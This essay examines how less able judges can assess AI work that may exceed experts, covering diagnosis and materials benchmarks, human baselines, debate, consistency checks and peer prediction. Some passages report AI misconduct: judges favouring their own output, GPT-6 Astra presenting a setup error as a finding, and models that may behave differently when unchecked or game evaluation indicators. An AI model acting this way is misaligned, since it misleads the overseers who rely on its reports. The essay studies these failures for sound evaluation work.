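On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that most medical AI takes in all of a patient's information at once, whereas MAI-DxO decides what to ask and which tests to order as it goes along. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the most likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check for mistakes.

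In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what they request. If they order a test that the real hospital never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that the test wouldn't help with the diagnosis.

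A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with this model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

MAI-DxO got 83 percent of these cases right. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the physicians got 36 percent right when they could use textbooks and online references, and 22 percent when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

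These are large differences, but the physicians were generalists working alone. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Each case also has a published diagnosis that doctors eventually found, so the test includes no cases that no doctor could diagnose. The study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats an individual generalist on hard cases, but it can't show that MAI-DxO beats medicine as a whole, although the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests a broader result.

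The panel of imaginary doctors may contribute less to the accuracy than it seems to. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent by itself and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. With the panel, it scored 79.9 percent and ordered $2,397 worth. A more expensive setting reached 85.5 percent. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the general-purpose model, and the panel mainly reduced spending on tests.

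The models may also have been trained on some of the cases, which the journal published between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues held back the newest 56 cases while developing the system, partly because many were published after the models' training ended. This safeguard is weaker for newer models, whose training data may include those cases.

Tests on real patients' records avoid some of these problems. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers an April study, also in *Science*, in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors. For one emergency patient, the model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms.

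A model can get the final answer right and still be weak at an earlier step. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises another April study, in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list before the decisive test result comes back. Microsoft's next study may provide more evidence on this, because patients at a Boston hospital will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently.

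### New materials that were not new

In chemistry, making a predicted material can confirm the prediction without settling whether the AI exceeded expert ability. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which looked stable enough to be worth making. Stability was scored with a standard calculation that estimates each crystal's energy. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This was good evidence that many of the predictions were sound, but chemists had reached those 736 without GNoME.

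On the same day, Gerbrand Ceder's group in Berkeley described the A-Lab, where robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The group reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Chemists objected to both claims. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri looked through GNoME's list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues examined each of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions at random. The predictions had given each metal its own position, and the software had misidentified the disordered compounds as the predicted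 ones. Ceder accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The same problem occurred again in 2025. Microsoft's system MatterGen designs crystals with a requested property, and a laboratory made one of its designs, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the product was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data.

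Someone had to know enough chemistry to identify what the furnace had produced before the experiment could be scored as a success. A measured property needs less interpretation. Microsoft had asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and the sample measured 169, and those numbers can be compared whether or not the compound was new. If an AI system designs a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature, a voltmeter reading will be more convincing evidence than an X-ray pattern.

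### What a fair human baseline needs

*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers conventionally call a problem "solved" once an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. The choice of baseline made a large difference in Microsoft's study, where letting physicians use books and online references cut the system's advantage from 3.8 times their accuracy to 2.3 times.

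A fair baseline needs people with the skill, time and tools that the claim specifies. They should get the same cases and information as the AI system and have a reason to try hard. If the claim is about how experts perform in real work, they should also work with their usual colleagues. The grader shouldn't know which answers came from the AI system and which came from people.

A claim about the best expert should be tested against the best expert rather than the average one, but the top score on a single test can be partly luck. If twenty equally good doctors would each get 36 percent right in the long run, the top scorer on a test of fifty cases will get about 49 percent by chance alone. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the best doctors on one set of cases and scoring them on another.

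It also helps to score a simple program on the same task. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a 1987 US government test of speech transcription in which the most advanced AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods. If a crude method also beats the experts, the task probably suits machines, and an AI system's victory is weak evidence of its sophistication.

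Kulveit and colleagues propose testing people and AI systems as teams. They are mainly concerned that contests between the two push developers to replace workers, but their proposal is also relevant to whether an AI system can beat experts who use AI or only unaided ones. They cite one study in which people and AI judged medical evidence more accurately together than either did alone, and another in which a more accurate AI system made the team less useful because people could not predict its mistakes.

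### From a good average to a single answer

When MAI-DxO and a doctor disagree about a case like those in the journal, and they make mistakes independently, the system will be right about 76 percent of the time, the doctor 9 percent, and neither in the rest. In an ordinary clinic where each is right 95 percent of the time, the system is more accurate overall than on the journal cases, but it is right in only about half of its disagreements with the doctor.

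An unusual answer deserves even more caution. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, retells a case from the *Science* paper in which a patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone looked for a nerve disorder. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach bypass surgery and ate little fruit, flagged scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed it.

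A system might recognize 90 percent of patients with scurvy and wrongly suggest it for one in a thousand of the others. If one patient in ten thousand has scurvy, then out of 100,000 patients the system will correctly identify nine and wrongly suspect about a hundred. Only 8 percent of its scurvy diagnoses will be right, though its overall accuracy may be excellent. A blood test is better evidence of whether a particular patient has scurvy than any average of the system's performance.

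Selection causes a similar problem. The opponents that beat KataGo steered it into positions it misjudged, and its record in other games didn't show how well it would play those positions. The same thing can happen without a hostile opponent. A chemist who picks the most promising of 380,000 predicted crystals will tend to pick ones whose predictions are too optimistic.

When there is no direct test of a contribution, the most useful figure is the average success rate of earlier contributions of the same kind, chosen in the same way. For example, a model's score on exam questions is a poor guide to whether its new battery design will work. The success rate of its earlier battery designs is a better guide, provided that the developer counts every design a laboratory tested, including the failures.

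## What a less able judge can establish in principle

Philosophers asked how a less able judge can assess an abler one long before there were strong AI systems. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe, such as a juror listening to two engineers explain why a bridge fell. The novice can't settle the question and has no time to learn the subject. But Goldman thought she could assess the experts instead of the question, using five kinds of evidence:

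- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and licenses
- signs of interest or bias
- their past record of right answers

When an AI system is more able than every human judge, even experts must judge its work as novices, and some of these kinds of evidence are then much more reliable than others.

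### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

Arguments lose the most value as evidence when a language model makes them. A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater knowledge, but he distrusts quick, smooth replies because coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies this way whether it is right or wrong. A judge can test how much its eloquence counts as evidence by asking the same model to argue the opposite case, and if she finds both cases equally convincing, she has learned nothing from either.

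The judge may learn more by having two equally able systems argue against each other, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 and called "debate". Each system looks for the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge only has to check that step. In an idealized version, debate lets a judge who could otherwise only check short written solutions settle a class of problems that theorists believe is far larger. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge can check the last disputed step, which she may not be able to do in a field she barely understands.

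For agreement, Goldman gives a calculation. Let $X$ mean that one expert believes a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ that a second expert does too. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If a second expert follows the first just as readily when the first is wrong, the second opinion adds no evidence. For example, an expert who accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones is 9 times as likely to accept a claim if it is true. That ratio rises to 81 if an equally good independent expert also accepts the claim, but it stays at 9 if a thousand people accept it only because the first expert did.

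Credentials give a less able judge little evidence that an AI system exceeds expert ability. Goldman points out that a degree records earlier experts' agreement that the graduate has mastered their methods and knows what they consider fundamental. An AI system that passes a medical examination has shown that it knows what the examiners know, but they can't certify that it knows more.

Evidence of bias is more useful here because a judge can often find it without knowing the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs that found unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organizations and 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A judge can likewise ask what a company gains by announcing an AI discovery. The AI system's own biases are harder to detect, because it has no financial interests to disclose and training may have given it tendencies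 that its developer did not intend.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. In 2001 almost nobody could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such questions must know something, even if the people checking never learn how she does it. Many of these questions have too many possible answers for luck to explain a long run of successes. The same reasoning applies to an AI system in any field where the results eventually become plain, as they do in the scored domains.

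A track record covers only questions whose answers people could check. A model's record of correctly diagnosing a thousand engine faults is not evidence that its moral advice is sound. The model may also behave differently when nobody can check its answers if its developer trained it only on checkable ones.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up Goldman's project and gives reasons to doubt that novices can reliably move from uncertainty to a better justified judgment in such cases. That is reasonable advice for someone who can leave a question open, but an official who has to approve or reject an AI-designed bridge must decide fairly soon and needs to know which evidence is least bad.

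### Fields where only experts can recognize experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens in fields where outsiders cannot check anyone's record. He calls a field "obvious" if it produces results that an ordinary adult can assess. Anyone can see whether an axe hits its target, and people who know nothing about aeronautical engineering can trust the field because planes rarely crash. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good results from bad ones.

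Outsiders can sometimes check a subtle field through an obvious one. Most people can't tell whether a particle physics paper is right, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics and their reactors work. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this "indirect calibration". Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a "cognitive island". He thinks the likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics.

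Nguyen thinks that someone with moderately good judgment can choose a good adviser on a cognitive island and improve. In his view, some philosophers go too far when they conclude that expert advice is useless there because the people who need it can't find it. But someone with bad judgment will probably choose a bad adviser, whose advice makes that judgment worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and he stresses that honest and careful people can fall into one.

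The same could happen to someone choosing between AI systems for moral advice. She would prefer the one whose answers seem wise to her, and after a year of its advice, they would seem even wiser. Her growing confidence would not be evidence that she had chosen well.

A field can stop being an island if outsiders gain ways to test its work. Nguyen suggests number theory as an example of a subtle field, and writes that to him a good proof is "indistinguishable from mechanically generated garbage". Outsiders can now use Lean, a proof assistant, to test whether a proof is correct, but they still have no test of whether a new concept in number theory is worth having.

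An AI system could also turn an ordinary field into something like an island by getting far ahead of its experts, who would then be in the position of Nguyen's outsiders. They could still use indirect calibration. For example, if engineers use the AI's theory to build a battery that works, physicists have some reason to trust the theory even if none of them understands it.

### A floor but no ceiling

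Every test depends on a judge, human or otherwise, that can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) works out what follows when the judge cannot tell some cases apart.

Mahran sorts all the cases a judge might see into classes, so that two cases belong to the same class if they look identical to the judge. This sorting is the judge's partition. The system under test, the "examinee", has a partition too. The theory has one axiom, which is that anyone's response to a case depends only on what they perceive of it. If $P_J(s)$ is what judge $J$ perceives in case $s$, then

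$$P_J(s)=P_J(t) \;\Longrightarrow\; J\text{'s verdict on } s = J\text{'s verdict on } t$$

One of Mahran's examples uses twenty worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so a valid and a flawed solution that both end in 7 look the same. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge shows the examinee a solution and accepts any reply that looks identical to it, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

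| Examinee | Notices flawed reasoning? | Misreads 8 as 3? | Result of the echo test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Passes on all twenty |
| B | No | No | Passes on all twenty |
| C | No | Yes | Fails on a 3 or an 8 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Fails on a 3 or an 8 |

A and B both pass, although A notices something that B and the judge miss. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can tell apart everything the judge can, but not whether it can tell apart anything more. C and D fail because they must give the same reply to a 3 and an 8, and the judge sees that one of those replies is wrong. D still notices more about reasoning than the judge does, so a failure doesn't mean that the examinee is worse than the judge overall.

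In general, an examinee $X$ is able to pass the echo test on every case exactly when

$$P_X(s)=P_X(t) \;\Longrightarrow\; P_J(s)=P_J(t)$$

The examinee never confuses two cases that the judge can tell apart. Mahran proves that no other test this judge can grade would establish more about which cases the examinee can tell apart, so harder questions don't raise the minimum ability that the judge can establish.

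Suppose a second judge joins who reads only the reasoning. Together the two judges can tell all twenty solutions apart, so A can now show that it notices flaws. But if A describes every solution as valid, it will fail on the flawed ones as B does, and the judges won't know whether A can't see the flaws or is choosing not to report them.

#### Assumptions, and the gap between discrimination and competence

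The theory assumes that the examinee has no memory of earlier questions and always gives the same answer to the same case. Real systems give varied answers, so an examinee that confuses two cases may get both right by guessing. Mahran shows that the chance of this is at most 1/4, or at most $4^{-m}$ if the judge presents each case $m$ times, which is less than one in a thousand for $m=5$. A bigger problem is that the floor is certain only if the judge has tried every case, and nobody can try every possible prompt. The theory also treats two cases as either identical or different to an observer, though real observers can distinguish cases to varying degrees.

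The theory is about discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Competence requires some discrimination, but it also requires other abilities. A photocopier would pass every echo test that used written material, yet it can't do arithmetic. A doctor who cannot distinguish two diseases that need different drugs will give patients with one of them the wrong drug, but even after learning to distinguish them, the doctor may still not know what to prescribe.

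Mahran accepts the awkward consequence that, by this definition, a language model that can copy its input already discriminates perfectly, because copying requires telling any two inputs apart. Its wrong answers therefore count as failures of competence. This makes the floor not very informative about current models, and the lack of a ceiling is the more useful half of the result.

Judges can check some work that they couldn't have done, such as finding the factors of a large number. Tools also help them judge more accurately, as Lean does for the correctness of proofs.

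#### When the indicators are missing

The absence of such indicators does not show that an AI system lacks ability. A system that has solved no famous problem and surprised no expert may not be very able, or it may not have been given a suitable problem, may not have tried, or may have done something the judges failed to recognize.

Finding no indicator is stronger evidence that a system lacks the ability when judges would have been likely to find one if the system were able. If they would have found one 90 percent of the time, finding none divides the odds that the system is able by about ten. If they are so poorly placed that they would have found one only 20 percent of the time, the odds fall by just a fifth. Mahran concludes that anyone who infers from a model's behavior alone that it lacks an ability has to assume that the model cooperated.

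### Consistency checks

A judge who can't grade an answer may be able to compare it with the same system's other answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr looked for sets of answers that could not all be right. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse as the years passed, which a record cannot do. An AI system making bail decisions granted bail to one defendant only after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

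These systems are now old, but the method does not depend on how able the system is. The judge needs only a rule that connects the answers, and doesn't have to know the best chess move or next decade's records. If the answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the judge can't tell which from the rule alone.

Paleka and other colleagues later measured inconsistency in money, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60 percent chance of winning the same election. Someone could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. The researchers found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate,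 which is useful because anyone can measure consistency before the results are known.

Consistency cannot confirm that an answer is true, however. A forecaster whose answers all follow from a detailed and coherent falsehood will pass every check, because the checks only compare its answers with one another. Consistency may also become a weaker sign of accuracy if developers train models to pass the checks, since a model can become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

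### Agreement among models

Agreement between answers is weaker evidence that they are correct when they all come from one model than when they come from several. Yang and colleagues describe training methods that reward a model for giving the same answer each time it attempts a question. Repetition helps with random slips, but a model that has misunderstood something will probably misunderstand it every time.

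Agreement between different models is better evidence, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time, and the second repeats 90 percent of the first one's correct answers. If it also repeats 60 percent of the wrong ones, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the chance that the shared answer is right rises from 80 to 86 percent. If it repeats only 5 percent of the wrong ones, the ratio is 18 and the chance rises to 99 percent.

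Real models often seem to make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement less informative. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would explain. They found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Agreement may therefore be least informative among the models that people most want to use as judges.

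Complete agreement among models can be a bad sign. Suppose that on one question in ten, a flaw in the training data leads every model to the same wrong answer. On the other nine, each model is independently right 80 percent of the time, and no two models give the same wrong answer.

| Models asked, all giving the same answer | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 75% |
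| 10 | 49% |

Agreement from a second model rules out many random mistakes. But ten imperfect models would rarely all be right about a hard question, so if all ten give the same answer, they are about as likely to share a flaw as to be right. In this example, eight matching answers out of ten would be much better evidence than ten, because a shared flaw would have misled all ten models.

Mahran similarly concludes that adding a judge helps a group tell more things apart only if the new judge notices a difference that all the others miss.

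### Peer prediction

Rewarding agreement also encourages people to say what everyone else is likely to say. Economists designed peer prediction to avoid this. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for situations such as product reviews, where nobody has an answer key. It scores an answer by how much it improves predictions of someone else's answer:

$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{the other person's answer} \mid \text{this answer})}{P(\text{the other person's answer})}$$

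Suppose that 10 percent of papers contain a serious flaw, and that two readers each form the right impression of a paper 80 percent of the time. The first reader thinks she has found a flaw. There is a 62 percent chance that the second will call the paper sound, because most papers are sound. If readers were rewarded for agreeing, the first would do better to call it sound too.

Under peer prediction, a reader scores higher on average by answering honestly. The second reader calls 26 percent of all papers flawed, but 38 percent of those in which the first reader has seen a flaw. When the first reader reports the flaw, she therefore makes the second reader's answer easier to predict, and her average score is about +0.04, compared with about −0.04 if she calls the paper sound.

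Jiaxin Wen and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). They had a model label a set of examples so that each label was easy to predict from the others and the labels did not contradict one another. Models trained on these labels did about as well on three tasks as models trained on the correct labels. The method can only bring out concepts that a model already has. It failed when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing led the model to that rule.

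Tianyi Alex Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen used peer prediction to evaluate models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). A small model scored each answer by how much it helped to predict other models' answers. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging because the small model can score answers this way without being able to tell which are true.

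But peer prediction rewards honest reports of what a model perceives, and models can share a false perception. If every model called papers with long titles flawed, their answers would predict one another perfectly. The method also needs a second system with independent information about the question. When only one system understands a contribution, the others' answers contain no useful information for its answer to predict. The researchers could confirm that their method worked because they already knew the right answers, but no one can check it that way on work beyond human ability.

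### AI systems as judges

Developers also ask one model to grade another's work. Goldfarb and colleagues built AI judges that applied written standards drawn from experts on the news. They scored the judges with F1, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect judge. Compared with the experts' consensus, the judges scored 0.81 and 0.97 on two measures of source quality and 0.86 on neutrality. A leading model without the experts' standards did much worse on source quality, and rewording its instructions did not close the gap.

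Two models can agree that an answer is balanced when an expert would disagree. Expert standards corrected this, but a judge that imitates experts is mainly useful when experts are scarce. It doesn't obviously help with work that the experts couldn't assess themselves.

An AI judge may also favor its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch graded the results by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

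A strong model might have good reason to prefer its own work, which will often be the best available. The preference is a bias only when the work is worse, and Epoch could tell when it was worse because people had graded it. Those grades partly reflect Epoch's taste, and people can be partial to work that resembles their own. In an earlier round of the tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye preferred a designer's simple chart to a cluttered one by Claude Fable 5.1 (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

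GPT-6 Astra also made a technical mistake in that round. In an experiment on other models, it set the response length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who read only its conclusion might have taken a setup error for a discovery, and a second model prone to missing the same error could have confirmed the finding.

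More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. If the same holds for future systems, the bias will be hardest to detect in the strongest ones, because fewer people will be able to tell when the rejected work was better.

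When a result can be measured, a judge doesn't have to rely on the model's opinion of it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise", but the researchers could check any such claim against their own measurement.

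## Combining the indicators and guarding against manipulation

Someone judging an AI contribution usually has more than one indicator, and likelihood ratios show how to combine them. Suppose that a model has designed a new catalyst. Before looking at the indicators, a judge puts the odds that the design exceeds expert ability at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. She then learns that several laboratories had tried and failed to make such a catalyst, that the design surprised experts, and that nobody else has come up with it. If the likelihood ratios are 5, 2 and 2, and the indicators are independent, the odds become

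$$\frac{1}{9}\times 5\times 2\times 2=\frac{20}{9}$$

which is a probability of about 69 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ratios.

Independence requires that, among designs that exceed expert ability, the surprising ones are no more likely than the rest to follow a history of failure, and that the same holds among designs that don't exceed it. Real indicators seldom meet this condition. Experts who know that several laboratories failed will find almost any solution surprising, and those laboratories were also the most likely to produce a second solution. If the surprise and the lack of rediscovery add no information beyond the failures, their likelihood ratios drop to 1, which makes the odds 5 to 9 and the probability about 36 percent.

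The right answer will usually lie in between. As in Goldman's calculation for two experts who agree, each new ratio should measure only what an indicator adds to those already counted. After a history of failure, for example, experts might be surprised by 90 percent of the designs beyond their ability and 75 percent of the others, which gives surprise a ratio of 1.2. If the lack of rediscovery adds a ratio of 1.1, the three ratios multiply to 6.6 and the probability is 42 percent.

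Occasionally one indicator strengthens another. Experts' confusion about a proof is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence once a program has verified the proof.

### The best of many attempts

A developer who announces only successes makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a very capable model would produce an impressive result on half of the problems it tried, and a mediocre model on a tenth of them. An impressive result from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 5. The table shows how this ratio changes if the developer tries more problems and reports only that at least one attempt succeeded.

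| Problems tried | Chance that a capable model succeeds at least once | Chance that a mediocre model does | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 |

A full count of attempts and successes is far more informative. Five successes in ten attempts give a likelihood ratio of about 165 in favor of the capable model. One success in ten gives a ratio of about 1/40, because a capable model would almost never do so badly. An announcement of one impressive result can therefore be good evidence for a model's ability or strong evidence against it, depending on the number of attempts, which the developer may not have published.

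*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, which found that one leading AI company had tested 27 private versions of a model there and published only the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the winner's score would have been about two standard deviations too high on average.

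Some research teams do report how many ideas they tried. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) states that about ten ideas were generated for each paper the team wanted to improve on, and only one worked. It also mentions a larger system, DeepScientist, whose developers reported 21 innovations from about 5,000 ideas, a success rate of 0.4 percent. A reader who saw only the 21 innovations would not know how rarely the system succeeded.

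Selecting the best of many attempts matters less when the result can be checked reliably. A theorem that Lean has accepted is proved even if 4,999 other attempts failed. The failures still matter for claims about the model's ability, and for any result measured so noisily that an attempt could score best by chance.

Other sciences deal with selective reporting through preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) describes a comparison in psychology that found positive results in 96 percent of standard papers and 44 percent of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Selective reporting may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

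The same article summarizes a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93 percent claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79 percent of those claims relied on a weak comparison. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In a sample of 1,122 cases in which researchers proposed replacing an existing method with AI, whether they reported a computing cost did not depend on whether the AI method did better. This is reassuring about cost figures, but it can't show how many disappointing results researchers never wrote up.

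Experiments with AI leave researchers unusually free to choose among results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices about the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the rules for excluding answers and the statistical analysis. With four reasonable options for each, one question could be tested by 1,024 different experiments. Automated research could make selective reporting much worse, so *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes public preregistration of AI-generated hypotheses. The archive would also preserve failures, which later researchers could learn from.

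### Manufactured indicators

A developer can also create an indicator that would not otherwise exist. Suppose that an indicator appears for 50 percent of contributions that exceed expert ability and 10 percent of those that don't, so its ratio is 5. Now suppose that whenever it would not arise naturally, the developer can manufacture it 40 percent of the time. The ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times 0.4}{0.1+0.9\times 0.4}=\frac{0.70}{0.46}\approx 1.5$$

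Starting from a probability of 10 percent, the indicator would now raise it to only 14 percent instead of 36.

This calculation overstates the indicator's value because it assumes that developers with excellent contributions manufacture evidence as often as other developers, though they have less need to. If only the other developers do it, the ratio is 0.50/0.46, or about 1.1, and the indicator is almost useless.

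Training a model on experts' ratings can have the same effect as deception, even without any intent to deceive. The table ranks the main indicators from hardest to easiest to produce artificially. The order is a rough judgment, and a careful evaluator could move some indicators up.

| Indicator | How a developer could produce it | How a system trained on it could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures recorded before the AI system existed | Pick old problems that few people tried, or exaggerate the effort | It can't change the past, but it could pick such problems too |
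| Scores on problems that outsiders chose and graded | Get hold of the problems early | Exploit a loose definition or a flaw in the scoring |
| Expert predictions collected in advance | Ask known pessimists, or describe the approach badly | Propose approaches that sound implausible |
| Adoption by outside users | Cut the price, or recruit partners with a stake in the product | Make its output appealing instead of good |
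| No second solution | Keep the problem secret | Favor problems that nobody else wants to solve |
| Agreement among AI judges | Choose judges with similar training | Learn what the judges reward |
| Expert praise, surprise or confusion | Quote only the experts who reacted that way | Write to impress or confuse them |

*Fixing Secondary Considerations in Patent Obviousness Analysis* (Liu, 2020) separates economic indicators, such as sales, licensing and copying, from technical ones, such as earlier failures and professional approval. Liu argues that the economic ones don't fit the current statute, under which the test is what a technical person would have found obvious. He would let courts use them if the statute or the definition of the skilled person were changed.

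Liu's division of indicators into technical and economic works less well as a guide to manipulation, for which who controls the evidence is a more useful question. A developer can train a model to win professional approval, a technical indicator, but would find it considerably harder to fake sales to skeptical outside customers, an economic one.

### Evidence from before and after the contribution

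A developer has the least control over things that happened before its system existed. This is one reason to sort evidence, as Karshtedt proposes, by whether it came before an invention or in response to it. Courts often instead compare the invention with earlier technology and, if it looks obvious, ask whether the indicators can overcome this "strong prima facie case".

*Agrizap v. Woodstream* (2008) concerned an electric rat trap in which the rat's body completed the circuit, whereas older traps had used a mechanical switch. The Federal Circuit found the new trap too similar to the older ones and dismissed the evidence of sales, copying and long-felt need in one sentence. Karshtedt points out that the court did not mention that the defendant had worked on such a trap for about a year and given up. He calls this kind of mistake "lumping", in which a court lets weak evidence, here the sales,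 discredit much better evidence because both are classed as "secondary".

In *Transocean v. Maersk* (2012), a case about offshore drilling, the indicators outweighed earlier literature that made the invention look obvious. The industry had been skeptical of the invention, and an article later named it among fifty key events or technologies in the industry's history. The court upheld the patent but noted that such evidence is rarely enough.

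A court that takes the indicators one at a time can reject evidence that would be persuasive in combination. Suppose that the technical comparison leaves odds of 1 to 9 that an invention was nonobvious, and that three independent indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 3. Each indicator alone raises the probability of nonobviousness to only 25 percent, so a court that asked whether each could overcome the technical case would reject all three. Together they have a ratio of 27, which raises the probability to 75 percent. The order of the evidence does not change this result, but it may greatly influence a judge who forms an opinion before hearing all of it.

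Karshtedt proposes that courts weigh all the evidence together, and he gives examples of how a patent owner could link later evidence to the filing date. If investors refused to fund a product early on, that suggests its later sales came from a risky line of research. Praise is more convincing if it comes soon after the invention, or from a fierce competitor that seldom compliments anyone.

In Karshtedt's scheme, independence matters more than timing. Patent applications typically stay secret for eighteen months, so rivals may keep working on a problem that someone has already solved. Karshtedt groups their failure with evidence from before the filing date, and considers it stronger than an earlier failure because the rivals had more knowledge to work with. By the same reasoning, specialists who attempt a problem that an AI system has solved, without having heard of the solution, provide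 independent evidence even if they start a month after the system finished.

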